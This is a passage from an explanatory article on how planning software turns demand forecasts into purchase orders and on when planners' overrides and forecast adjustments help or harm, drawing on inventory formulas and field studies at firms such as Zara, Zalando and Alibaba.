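# Human review in automated supply chain planning: which recommendations to execute, which to check and which to reserve for people

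## How planning software reaches an order, and where a person can step in

Supply chain planning means deciding what a company should buy, make, move and keep in stock so that goods are there when customers want them. Most large companies now own planning software, often sold as an "advanced planning system", which forecasts demand for each item at each location and uses the forecast to work out what to order, from whom and when. Each action the software proposes is a recommendation. The person who reviews it, changes it or lets it through is a planner, though in retail this may be a buyer, a merchant or a store manager.

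Planning software usually produces far more recommendations than planners can read, so a company has to decide which ones to execute without review and what its planners should do with their time. Both decisions depend on how the software arrives at an order, because a person can change the result at several steps.

### From sales history to a recommended order

The example throughout is an invented wholesale distributor whose software issues 20,000 order recommendations a week, worth $900 each on average. One is for a bottled juice that the distributor buys at $9 a case and sells to shops at $12.

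The calculation starts from past sales. A simple forecasting method, exponential smoothing, moves last week's forecast part of the way towards what shops bought. If the forecast was 48 cases, shops bought 58, and the method closes a fifth of the gap, the new forecast is 50 cases a week. Newer systems use machine learning and also draw on prices, promotions and weather, but they produce the same kind of forecast.

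The distributor orders every Monday and the juice arrives two weeks later. Those two weeks are the lead time. Next Monday's order will arrive in three weeks, so today's order and the stock already in the warehouse or on the way have to last until then. Expected demand over those three weeks is 150 cases.

Actual demand will come in above or below 150, and the distributor holds some extra, the safety stock, against the chance that it comes in above. How much extra depends on which mistake costs more. A case short loses the $3 margin. A case left over costs, say, $1, counting storage, the money tied up and the risk that the juice passes its date. Now consider adding one more case to the stock. With probability *p* demand turns out too low to need it, and it costs $1. With probability 1 − *p* it sells and earns $3. Adding cases pays until *p* × 1 equals (1 − *p*) × 3, and solving for *p* gives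 the critical fractile:

critical fractile = margin lost per unit short ÷ (margin lost per unit short + cost per unit left over) = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

The distributor should hold enough juice to meet all demand in three cycles out of four. It should accept running out in the fourth, because the stock needed to prevent that would cost more than the extra sales would earn. If unsold juice had to be thrown away at a loss of the full $9, the fractile would drop to 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25, and the distributor should stock less than it expects to sell.

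To convert 0.75 into cases, the software needs a measure of how wrong the forecast tends to be. Suppose the weekly error has a standard deviation of 20 cases and errors in different weeks are unrelated. Over three weeks, the standard deviation is then 20 × √3, or about 35 cases. If the errors follow a normal distribution, demand stays below the forecast plus 0.67 standard deviations three times out of four, so the safety stock is about 23 cases and the target is 173. The warehouse holds 48 cases and another 25 are on the way, so the software recommends ordering 100 more, for $900.

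### From recommendation to purchase order

In Microsoft's Dynamics 365, a common business system, the recommendation at this stage is a "planned order", and nothing has yet been ordered. *Firm planned orders*, a page in the product's manual, describes three ways to turn it into a real order. A planner can tick planned orders in a list and release them by hand, though a second button releases everything in the list, ticked or not. The planning run can automatically release orders dated within a set number of days, so a one-week setting releases everything due to start that week. A saved query can also select orders by their properties and release them on a schedule, which lets a company automate one supplier's orders and leave another's to people. Microsoft warns that careless use of the query can create "massive numbers of unwanted" orders, and tells users to preview the list first.

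According to a Microsoft support note, purchase requisitions and purchase orders have approval workflows but planned orders do not, so formal approval may come later than one would expect. By the time a purchase order exists, the software may have merged all the planned orders for one supplier into a single document with a line for each. A manager approving a sixty-line order can easily miss one absurd line if the total looks plausible.

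The purchase order then goes to the supplier by e-mail or as an electronic message between the two companies' systems. After that, a correction usually needs the supplier's consent.

### Where a person can step in

A planner can correct the data before the software calculates the juice order. If someone has recorded the lead time as four weeks when the juice takes two, the software plans for five weeks of demand and recommends 207 cases, more than double the right amount. Cutting the order by hand won't prevent the same mistake next Monday. Sales history can also mislead, because recorded sales understate what shops wanted in a week when the juice ran out.

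*Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) report by Garro, Caffrey and colleagues (2026), describes a medical technology company that had the same problem as in the juice example, on a large scale. Its lead times, capacity limits and rules for counting existing stock did not match actual operations, so the system overstated how much to produce even when demand figures were accurate, and planners resorted to manual overrides. The company corrected the settings, checked its forecasts and repaired its planning process. Within months, the demand figure driving its plans had fallen by about $100 million with no loss of service. BCG uses the case to promote this kind of repair, and several changes happened at once, so the reduction is weak evidence for the effect of any one of them.

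A planner can also change the forecast. If she learns that a supermarket customer will run a promotion in the third week, she can add 40 cases to the forecast, and the software will recalculate and recommend ordering 140. This is an input adjustment, in which she changes a number the software calculates from but not the rest of the calculation.

Settings such as service targets have wider effects, because one setting often governs hundreds of items. A service target here means the chance of getting through a cycle without running out. Some systems use the term for the share of demand they fill from stock, which gives a different number. If a sales director raises the juice's target from 75% to 95%, the recommendation rises from 100 cases to 134. By the fractile formula, 95% is the right target only if a leftover case costs about 16 cents. A director who thinks the cost is nearer a dollar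 has made an expensive choice, possibly without noticing.

Sometimes the software offers several options. Two academics, Saravanan Venkatachalam and Arunachalam Narayanan, describe such a case in Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026). A maker of consumer goods has an approved plan with service above its 95% target. Five days into the month, orders in its eastern region are running more than 5% above plan, and a competitor appears to have run out of stock. A monitoring program triggers a forecasting program, which revises only the eastern forecast, and then a simulation, which projects a stockout within 14 days and a fall in service from 96% to just over 80%. A third program compares rushing production, doing nothing, and moving 1,000 units from an overstocked central warehouse. It recommends the move and gives planners the costs and a statement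 of confidence. Planners still have to approve the move, but the software has already selected the alternatives they see, and a planner who knows of a better one has to suggest it herself.

When people speak of human review, most mean final approval. The planner accepts the 100 cases, rejects them or enters a different number, which is called an override. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) observe in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* that most firms still let managers override the tool, on the reasoning that managers may know things it does not.

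A person can also step in after the software has started to act, by auditing executed orders or by stopping the system. An audit can use records such as the release history that Microsoft keeps for each planned order. It comes too late to stop the juice already on the truck, but it can show that a lead time has been wrong for months. In the Microsoft product, setting the relevant time limits to zero switches off automatic release for the items they cover. This does not cancel purchase orders already with suppliers, and a company that also releases orders by scheduled query has to halt those jobs separately. Whoever has the authority to stop the system therefore needs to know every way an order can be released.

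How these points compare as places to spend a planner's hour is a question for a later section.

### Control and oversight

In 2021, Robert Boute and Jan Van Mieghem, who study operations management, distinguished between control and oversight, which sorts these points by what the person is responsible for. Under control, a person makes each decision, with whatever help the software gives. Under oversight, the system makes the decisions and a person supervises it by watching results, correcting inputs and settings, and stepping in when something looks wrong. Conference slides by Boute (2021) show this change across four levels of software that monitors a supply network. At the first level, the software only makes events visible. At the second it sends alerts, at the third it makes recommendations while users decide, and at the fourth it runs the network without human intervention. The move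 from control to oversight happens between the third and fourth levels.

The trade more often talks of people being "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but the meanings of these labels vary. *Increase Human and Machine Intelligence Through Reciprocal Augmentation* (Tohamy, 2021), a blog post from the research company Gartner, describes a person who relies heavily on analytics but still makes the decision as "on the loop", and a person who only supervises as "out of the loop". Elsewhere, "on the loop" commonly means supervising. Venkatachalam and Narayanan use it for a design in which software monitors and planners approve the action, which counts as control under Boute and Van Mieghem's distinction. A company that buys a "human-on-the-loop" system should ask who makes the decision when nobody responds to an alert.

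The planners at the invented distributor don't have time to check every order properly. The five of them have 100 hours a week in total for review, and a proper check takes ten minutes, since it might mean looking at recent orders, reading a customer's email and perhaps calling the supplier. They can therefore check 600 orders a week, or 3% of the 20,000 recommendations. At average value, those orders come to $540,000 out of $18 million. Checking every order would take about 3,300 hours a week, which would require some 167 planners. If the distributor instead required its five planners to approve every order, they would have 18 seconds for each and would in practice be releasing the whole list without checking it.

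Review hours are more likely to shrink than to grow. *AI drives supply chain headcount down* (Gibson, 2026), an article on the trade site IT-Online, reports Gartner's finding that nearly half of supply chains had cut staff over two years, by an average of 10.5% and mainly because of AI. Two thirds of the leaders said the cuts fell mostly on entry-level jobs. If the distributor lost 10.5% of its review hours, it could make only 537 checks a week.

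### How far firms have gone

Gartner surveyed 243 senior leaders between 11 November and 18 December 2025, all at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 83% of the organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning, and 51% had spent between $3 million and $10 million. Gartner predicts that by 2030 only 5% of organisations with some planning automation will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. Its analysts see the most room for automation in routine work such as replenishment, and expect people to keep making decisions on network design and inventory policy.

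That forecast is hard to reconcile with the distributor's case, where 97% of recommendations would go out without a ten-minute check. Much depends on what counts as a decision. If every order counts, routine reorders of products such as juice far outnumber everything else a planning department decides, but if decisions are counted by type, replenishment is only one among dozens. A planner who releases a whole list with one click is also recorded as having made every decision on it, so a company can look cautious in such figures even when almost nobody reads the orders.

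Other Gartner predictions give much higher figures because they measure different things. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of enterprises using supply chain software will have adopted features with AI agents by 2030, up from 5% in 2025, but a company can have such features and still approve every order by hand. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of supply chain disruptions would be resolved without human intervention by 2031. Neither directly contradicts the earlier 5% prediction, though the three are somewhat hard to reconcile.

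Garro and colleagues at BCG surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in the last quarter of 2025. Over 70% of the companies had invested in an advanced planning system. Asked which uses of technology had delivered the most value, 74% of leaders named dashboards and reporting, and 41% named handling exceptions, which are recommendations that a rule or score flags for human attention. Only about one in five named planning automation or AI, and 7% named AI agents or generative AI. Garro and colleagues also describe planners who go back to spreadsheets after the new system arrives, so some recommendations get neither control nor oversight because nobody uses them. The survey relies on leaders' impressions and, like Gartner's, is a year old.

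Both publishers benefit if companies find autonomous planning slow and difficult to achieve, because those companies buy advice. Gartner sells research and advice to executives and technology providers. When Gartner (2025) announced that autonomous planning had passed the "peak of inflated expectations", the same release promoted a planning summit in Denver and a report for paying clients. BCG's report finds that companies haven't redesigned their processes and decision rights, which is work BCG sells as a consultancy, and the subtitle, *Why AI Alone Isn't Enough*, is close to a sales pitch. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and BCG would have little reason to invent the 7%, since it also hopes to sell AI projects. But the surveys are better evidence of what managers had bought and how they felt about it than of how many orders go out without anyone reading them.

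Some companies have automated much of their planning. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, studied a Chinese vending retailer with more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 different items, where an autonomous system handles replenishment. The open question there was how many of the system's decisions workers should be free to override.

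## When planners' corrections improve a plan and when they harm it

The usual argument for letting planners change recommendations is that they have information the software lacks, such as news that a carrier has lost a truckload of juice.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an ordering experiment, this kind of knowledge helped participants improve on a model's recommendations. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, recommended each order with the help of a conventional ordering formula, and participants then chose the final quantity. They tended to change the recommended quantity after sudden jumps in demand, when shipments had gone missing and when the seasons changed. The missing shipments are the clearest case. The formula kept counting lost goods as stock in transit and so ordered too little. The model didn't always correct for this, but people ordered more.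 Likewise, if the 25 cases of juice on their way to the distributor never arrive, the distributor's stock will run 25 cases below target until someone deletes them from the record.

Planners at work have thousands of items to look after and colleagues who want things from them, and the field data are less flattering.

### What happened to 147,000 forecasts

Most of the field evidence concerns forecasts. A company that keeps both the software's forecast and the planner's adjusted one can compare them with later sales to see which was closer.

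Planners often change the forecasts their software produces. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a 2007 article by Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin, describes four companies where planners changed 75% of them on average. The rate was 91% at a food manufacturer and only about 8% at a retailer, but four people at the retailer had over 26,000 forecasts to handle each week.

In the largest test of whether adjusting forecasts is worthwhile, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them all in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy, and reduced the tendency to err in one direction, for only just over half of the items. That is a little better than it sounds, because random changes to a decent forecast would make it worse more often than not, but it is still little benefit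 for the hours planners spend.

Companies vary widely around this average. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a 2023 draft of the same analysis, in which the figure for improved accuracy ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. These are apparently percentages of items. A company therefore can't assume its own planners are near the average.

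Upward adjustments were also more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones typically improved it, particularly when they were large. An earlier study of four companies, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), had suggested a general bias towards optimism. Size probably matters because planners rarely halve a forecast without a reason, whereas anyone can add 5% on a hunch. In *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), small adjustments also made little difference to accuracy, so the time spent on them was mostly wasted.

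Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. This is the finding hardest to reconcile with the usual defence of review. The forecasters seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) gave a large error in the previous forecast as an example of what can prompt a change. One bad week is often noise, and the software has already taken it into account.

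Service targets are another poor reason to adjust a forecast, because the software already allows for them in the safety stock. Yet Fahimnia and colleagues report earlier experiments in which people forecast higher when the service target was high, even when they were told to predict the most likely demand and rewarded for accuracy. Their own experiment had 313 participants, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. The tendency to forecast too high under a high target was stronger during promotions.

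If a planner raises a forecast to guard against running out, the distributor pays twice for the same protection, because the software already adds safety stock. Suppose the planner raises the juice forecast from 50 cases a week to 55. Over three weeks that adds 15 cases, on top of the software's usual 23 cases of safety stock. The distributor then covers demand in about 86% of cycles, although its costs justify only 75%.

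Some upward adjustments that look bad in these data may still have made money, because the data measure accuracy rather than profit. Suppose a planner hears a rumour of a promotion that would sell 40 extra cases of the juice. On the juice's cost figures, ordering for a promotion that never happens costs the distributor about $21, and ignoring one that does happen costs about $35. Ordering the 40 cases therefore pays on average if she thinks the promotion is more than about 38% likely. She would be right to follow that rule even though she would often order for promotions that never happened. If unsold juice had to be thrown away at a loss of $9 a case, she would need to be much surer before ordering.

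Fildes and colleagues also applied a debiasing procedure to the adjusted forecasts, which improved them. In its simplest form, such a procedure compares a planner's past adjustments with actual sales. If her promotions have on average sold half the extra cases she expected, the software treats her next adjustment of +40 cases as +20. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, describes research by Brau and colleagues that used the same principle, with a machine detecting and correcting the bias in people's adjustments. This worked better than ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field. Planners evidently know something useful, but they overstate it in a fairly regular way.

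### Store managers who moved their orders

The best-known field study of order changes is more favorable to people. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations in five stores of a supermarket chain. Managers received order advice from an automated system and consistently moved orders from the busiest days to earlier, quieter ones.

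By the system's logic this was a mistake, because it meant ordering before the stock was needed. But how much the managers ordered early depended on, among other things, case size relative to daily sales, shelf space, product variety and the uncertainty of demand. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were allowing for two things the system ignored: the cost of handling goods in the shop and the chance of selling more by keeping shelves better stocked. For example, a large case of a slow seller may not fit on the shelf, so someone has to carry part of it to the back room and bring it out again later, which is harder on a busy delivery day.

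The researchers then wrote a rule that changed the system's orders the way the managers did. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same number of days' stock. So the managers' knowledge was real, and the company could get most of its value without having them change orders by hand. The evidence is from one chain, and the conclusion about motives comes from statistical patterns, not from a trial with and without the managers' changes.

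Managers sometimes change the timing of orders without a good reason. In the field experiment reported in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none, and the researchers suspected behavioural bias. An override log from either this company or the supermarkets would show managers ordering on days the system hadn't recommended. But in the supermarkets, the changes followed product features that plausibly carry a cost, and a company can check its own log for the same pattern.

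### Private information and awkward instructions

Some overrides are unrelated to what the person knows about demand or costs. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm chose the box for each package and the order in which to pack the items. Workers deviated from its instructions on 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and these changes slowed packing.

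Sun and colleagues separated two reasons workers deviate from an algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows more than the algorithm and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or doesn't want to carry out the instruction exactly. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, illustrates the second with a package of many or oddly shaped items. The algorithm may be right that everything fits, but working out how to pack it takes longer than fetching a bigger box.

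The researchers left workers free to deviate but changed the instructions. Their new algorithm used machine learning to predict which packages workers would switch to a larger box, and prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one for two weeks in 2018. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, average packing time fell by 4.5%. The share that workers moved to a larger box than prescribed fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, so the new algorithm solved only part of the problem. The larger boxes may cost more, but Miller reports that the time saved was worth more, with possible savings of over $2.6 million a year.

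Planning differs from packing, but planners also get awkward instructions. Suppose the distributor's software splits a juice order between two suppliers and three delivery dates to save $6, and the planner replaces it with one order because she doesn't want to chase three deliveries. A forecasting course won't change what she does, even though her override looks like a judgement about how much juice the shops will buy. The distributor should check whether her overrides follow features of the recommendation, such as the number of deliveries, or events outside it, such as a customer's promotion. The first kind are predictable, and the software can often make them unnecessary.

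### Two studies of prices

Some of the strongest evidence on overrides comes from pricing in fashion retail. The results don't carry over directly to purchase orders, because a price cut takes effect at once and the retailer can reverse or deepen it later, while a purchase order commits money weeks ahead. But in both cases, software optimises a number and a person who knows the goods can change that number.

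*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied clearance sales at Zara. Before Zara introduced pricing software, managers divided the remaining stock by the weekly sales rate and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. They also merged price groups to have fewer prices to set. The software was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean ending the sale with some clothes unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

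When Zara extended the system to other countries, many managers kept setting prices as they had before. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61% of the recommendations for countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% for franchise countries. The median recommendation was no further price cut, but the median decision was a cut of about 20%. For Zara's own shops, each extra week that the stock would last raised the probability of an override by 2.3%, and each extra price to set raised it by 6.8%. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to rely more on the software when they had more prices to set.

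Zara's managers earned more when revenue rose, so bad incentives don't explain this. They were focusing on the wrong measure. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more often brought in less revenue, though that comparison alone can't rule out that they also had harder countries to sell in. Zara first added the revenue measure to the screen, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed the advice. It then added a reference point for the measure, and the rate at which franchise managers followed the advice rose by 9.5 percentage points.

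*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes category managers at Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, who could deepen an algorithm's discounts but not reduce them. Researchers could block the managers' changes at random. The managers knew fashion well and could spot a trend before it appeared in the data. But they proposed the same discount for a product in every country, whereas the algorithm set a separate one for each country.

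Before the experiments, the researchers ranked the managers' price changes by how much the software forecast each would raise or lower profit margin compared with the algorithm's price. They reasoned that when the software forecasts a much lower margin for the manager's price, any extra knowledge the manager has is unlikely to make up the difference.

The first experiment covered only the worst-ranked half of the managers' price changes, on about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days the company blocked the changes for a randomly chosen group without the managers' knowledge. Blocking them raised prices in that group by 30%, reduced revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because the base was small, as some of these products were losing money under the managers' discounts.

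The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every change. Where managers had proposed a discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change by a statistically significant amount. But blocking the better-ranked half of the changes reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise it, although this time the gain wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was also too short to show what the company eventually got for the clothes that higher prices left unsold.

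Together, the experiments are a good argument against accepting every override or banning them all. They also show that a company can sort overrides in advance using a forecast it already has.

### Little history, and people with an interest

Planners' knowledge of the goods should matter most where the software has the least data to learn from. Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers tested this at a car parts retailer and describe the work in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. The retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average shop has room for only about 25,000. A model recommended which parts to stock in each shop, not how many to order, and a handful of managers could override its recommendations.

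In the one product category studied, planners overrode 48% of the recommendations. They were probably wrong to do so in 38% of all decisions, or roughly four in five overrides. In another 10% of decisions, they accepted a recommendation they might have improved.

The managers' judgement was worth more when the model had little history or when demand was volatile. They seem to have sensed this, even though they had no indicator of how well the model was doing. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and about 6% higher for parts with volatile demand than for steadier ones. These small differences suggest that the managers chose when to override only slightly better than at random. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) summarises a similar result from one of the spare-parts experiments covered in the next section. Merchants' information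 advantage seemed to grow where the machine had little sales history, although letting them override it did harm on average.

Pressure from independent shop owners made the managers' decisions worse. These owners were careful with cash and regarded the model as a sales ploy. Managers removed a part in 7% of their overrides for company-owned shops, compared with 37% for independent shops, where they often removed parts that would probably have sold.

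This complicates the finding that downward forecast adjustments tend to help. Those adjustments probably helped because they went against the usual optimism, so a planner needed a reason to make them. At the parts retailer, downward adjustments were the easy ones to make because the shop owner wanted them. A correction deserves more trust when it goes against what the people around the planner want.

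### Signs that a correction will help

Suppose two of the distributor's planners each raise a juice order from 100 cases to 140. Ana has an email from a supermarket with the dates of a promotion, and has checked that the forecast doesn't already include it. Ben remembers that the juice ran out last month. The order record shows the same change for both, so the distributor has to ask each planner for the reason and its source when they make the change.

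Ana's reason is a specific fact that the software lacks and someone else can verify. Without her check, she might count the extra sales twice. Ben is reacting to a past stockout, but the safety stock was already set with the expectation that the juice would run out in one cycle out of four.

The software can also calculate what an override would cost if the planner had no new information. Using the juice's figures, that cost is about $21 for 40 extra cases and about $380 for 400, so a planner needs much better information to justify the larger change. This measure is close to Zalando's ranking, which has the best support of any sign here because researchers tested it by blocking changes at random, though only on prices.

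The distributor should give more weight to a correction on a new product, or on a product with erratic sales, than to the same correction on a product that sells steadily. It should give less weight to a correction that applies the same percentage to a whole region or product range, since local knowledge is rarely that uniform. It should also ask who wanted the change, because a sales manager with a target to meet will usually want more stock, while a shop owner short of cash will want less.

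Recurring overrides need different treatment. If Ana moves the juice delivery from Friday to Wednesday every week because the loading bay is full on Fridays, she is probably right, and the distributor should add the loading bay's capacity to the software so that she no longer has to move the delivery herself.

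## Reviewing the forecast, the settings or the final order

Suppose Ana wants the software to act on the promotion she has confirmed. She can get to 140 cases either by adjusting the forecast or by overriding the order. Two field experiments in car-parts retail suggest that the choice could matter a good deal. Merchants in one cost their company money by overriding a tool's decisions, while those in the other made money by changing a forecast.

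### Two experiments in car-parts retail

Kesavan and Kushwaha found in a 2020 experiment that merchants' overrides of a tool's recommendations reduced profitability by 5.77%. The tool recommended removing certain parts from certain stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each part, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchants in the other 85%. The experiment covered about 4,400 parts and 2,800 stores. Since every part had stores in both groups, the result can't come from one group having better-selling parts.

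Overrides lowered profitability on average, but they raised it for parts in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining parts. Per part and store, the gain on growing parts was roughly three times the loss on the others, so the overall loss must come from the much larger number of older parts. The average effect is rather imprecise, and in several of the researchers' robustness checks it is significant only at the 10% level. The difference between new and old parts holds up better.

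The later experiment, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), let merchants intervene earlier in the calculation, by changing the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with running the algorithm without them. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele split the sample by part this time, so that merchants could adjust the forecasts for some parts and the algorithm handled the rest alone. In the sample, 24 merchants managed 17,476 parts from 96 suppliers.

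Profits rose most for high-margin parts, parts with little sales history and parts from large suppliers. "High-margin" here means high total profit in the previous year, not high profit per unit. The top tenth of parts on that measure produced 66% of the gain, and the top fifth produced 97%. In three of the lower tenths, adjustments reduced profit. If the merchants had adjusted forecasts only for the top 30% of parts, the gain would have been about 7% larger, for less than a third of the work. That cut-off comes from looking at the results afterwards, so it may not be exactly the same for another company. The merchants don't seem to have noticed the pattern, since they changed the forecasts for 82% of established high-margin parts and 79% of established low-margin ones.

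Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when an adjustment makes a forecast less noisy. Every adjustment adds some noise of its own, and it helps only if it tends to go against the algorithm's error, upwards when the algorithm is too low and downwards when it is too high. In symbols, with *e* for the algorithm's error and *a* for the adjustment,

variance of the new error = variance of *e* + variance of *a* + 2 × covariance of *e* and *a*

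Adjustments therefore reduce the error variance only if their covariance with the error is negative and larger in size than half their own variance. At the retailer, the adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the error of −2,065, so they cut the error variance by about 1,770. A merchant with real but weak information could fail to meet this condition and make the forecasts worse.

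The improvement was greatest for growing parts, where merchants cut the mean squared error by more than half. For parts from large suppliers, profits rose without a measurable gain in accuracy, so a company that judged its merchants by accuracy alone would have missed that benefit.

Neither experiment varied the review point, so the difference of more than ten percentage points between the two headline results can't be credited to it. To test its effect, a retailer would have to use the same merchants and the same kinds of parts, and randomly assign whether merchants could change the forecast, the final decision or nothing. The 2020 experiment also covered only one sort of override, keeping a part the tool recommended removing, whereas a changed forecast could put a part into more stores or fewer. The percentages have different bases, because the first comes from cases where merchants disagreed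 with the tool and the second also includes parts they left alone. The tools may also have differed in quality, and a better tool leaves merchants less to improve.

The firmest finding, common to the experiments, is that merchants helped with new parts. Results differed for older parts. Forecast adjustments raised profits on established parts with high margins, while overrides lowered profits on mature parts. The difference in review point could explain this, but so could any of the other differences between the experiments.

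### The same knowledge entered in two places

An example suggests why the review point might matter. Suppose the distributor orders a winter punch once a year. As with the juice, each case short loses $3 and each case left over costs $1. The software forecasts demand of 100 cases, with a standard deviation of 26, and recommends ordering 118. A planner has heard that a rival wholesaler is dropping the punch, and she expects demand of 130.

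If she enters 130 as the forecast, the software adds safety stock and orders about 148. If she types 130 into the order field, the distributor buys 130 and has no safety stock. The punch then runs out in half of such cases. At these costs the critical fractile is 0.75, so it should run out in only a quarter.

The mismatch cost is the profit lost on missing cases plus the cost of leftover ones. For normally distributed demand, the expected mismatch cost is (3 + 1) × 26 × 0.318, or about $33, at the best order and (3 + 1) × 26 × 0.399, or about $41, at an order equal to average demand. (The decimals are the heights of the standard normal curve at 0.67 and at 0.) Her knowledge is the same in both cases, so the mistake of entering it as an order adds about $8 to the expected cost.

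People do seem to make this mistake. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, an article from the Culverhouse College of Business, describes decades of laboratory studies in which people ordered close to average demand even when the costs called for more or less. Researchers call this the pull-to-centre effect, and for a long time it seemed to persist even as people gained experience. The article also covers a newer paper by Deck, *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, whose title suggests that practice may help, though someone who orders punch once a year gets very little of it.

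Rekik and colleagues (2017) showed that correctly adjusting an order is equivalent to deriving a new one from an updated demand distribution. The planner could have added her 30 extra cases to the recommended 118 by hand to get 148. Ana did this with the promotion, which is why both methods gave her the same answer. A company that has to let planners change orders should therefore ask them how many cases to add or subtract, so that the order still includes the safety stock.

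All this assumes that the planner is right about the 130. If she has overstated the increase by a factor of two, as planners often do with upward adjustments, average demand is really 115 and the ranking changes:

| What the planner does | Order | Expected cost if average demand is 130 | Expected cost if it is 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 | $58 | $39 |
| Types 130 as the order | 130 | $41 | $33 |
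| Enters 130 as the forecast | 148 | $33 | $38 |

In the last column, typing the order gives almost the best result because leaving out the safety stock happens to cancel her optimism. Entering the forecast instead carries her full optimism into the order and adds safety stock on top. So the argument for reviewing forecasts holds only if the forecasts are reasonably unbiased or someone corrects them before the software uses them.

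### Correcting the planner's forecast

Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms*, proposes a method of doing this called FIND (Forecast to Individualized Normative Distribution). The manager gives a single estimate of demand, and FIND uses her historical forecasts to work out how likely each level of demand is when she gives that estimate. The order then follows from this probability distribution and the costs. If demand has averaged 115, with a standard deviation of 26, when the punch planner forecast 130, the software should order about 133.

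The method allows for the manager's own bias and converts a forecast into an order, leaving her to notice information the software lacks. In eight experiments, FIND outperformed every other way of ordering that Flicker considered. In the last four, participants got their hint about demand from images, colours and tones instead of numbers, to imitate the vague impressions managers often have, and FIND did equally well. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' summary in *Management Science*, lists both people's own orders and algorithms working alone among the methods FIND beat.

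In these experiments, the participants' hints contained information because the researcher had put it there. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence of such information in company forecasts. FIND also needs a record of what each person predicted and what happened next. The distributor could build this record for juice within months, but for a product it orders once a year, or for a planner who started in March, it would have to use records from similar cases.

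Changing the question can also help. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking people how far the algorithm should move its forecast to allow for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. An answer such as "+30, because a rival is dropping the product" adds less random error than a whole forecast, which requires the person to estimate again everything the algorithm has already estimated. The question works only if planners know what the algorithm already takes into account. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%.

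Planners can contribute just a direction instead of a number. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) analysed more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at judging whether a forecast should go up or down and how large a cut should be, but bad at judging how large an increase should be. The light-touch method uses the judgements they are good at and keeps their involvement to a minimum. For the punch, that would mean believing the planner when she says demand will exceed 100 but doubting her figure of 130.

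Light-touch forecasting performed about as well as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut the time people spent planning by 38%. If it shortened the distributor's ten-minute checks by the same proportion, planners could do about 970 a week instead of 600. The real saving would be smaller, because planners spend much of each check reading emails and calling suppliers, which a different forecasting method would not speed up.

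The algorithm can also learn how much weight to give a planner's judgement. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, which combines a laboratory experiment with a field study, tested such a method, called Human-Guided Learning. The method was more accurate than letting planners adjust the forecast, correcting their bias afterwards, averaging their forecast with the algorithm's, or using their judgement as another input to the model. If that result holds elsewhere, the plain forecast adjustment that made money in car parts is one of the weaker ways to use merchants' knowledge.

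### Settings, and cases where the formula is wrong

Some of what planners know isn't about demand. Suppose the juice supplier warns that deliveries will take three weeks instead of two. If the planner changes the lead time, the software plans for four weeks and orders 154 cases instead of 100. If she instead adds a week's sales to the order by hand, she gets 150, nearly the same.

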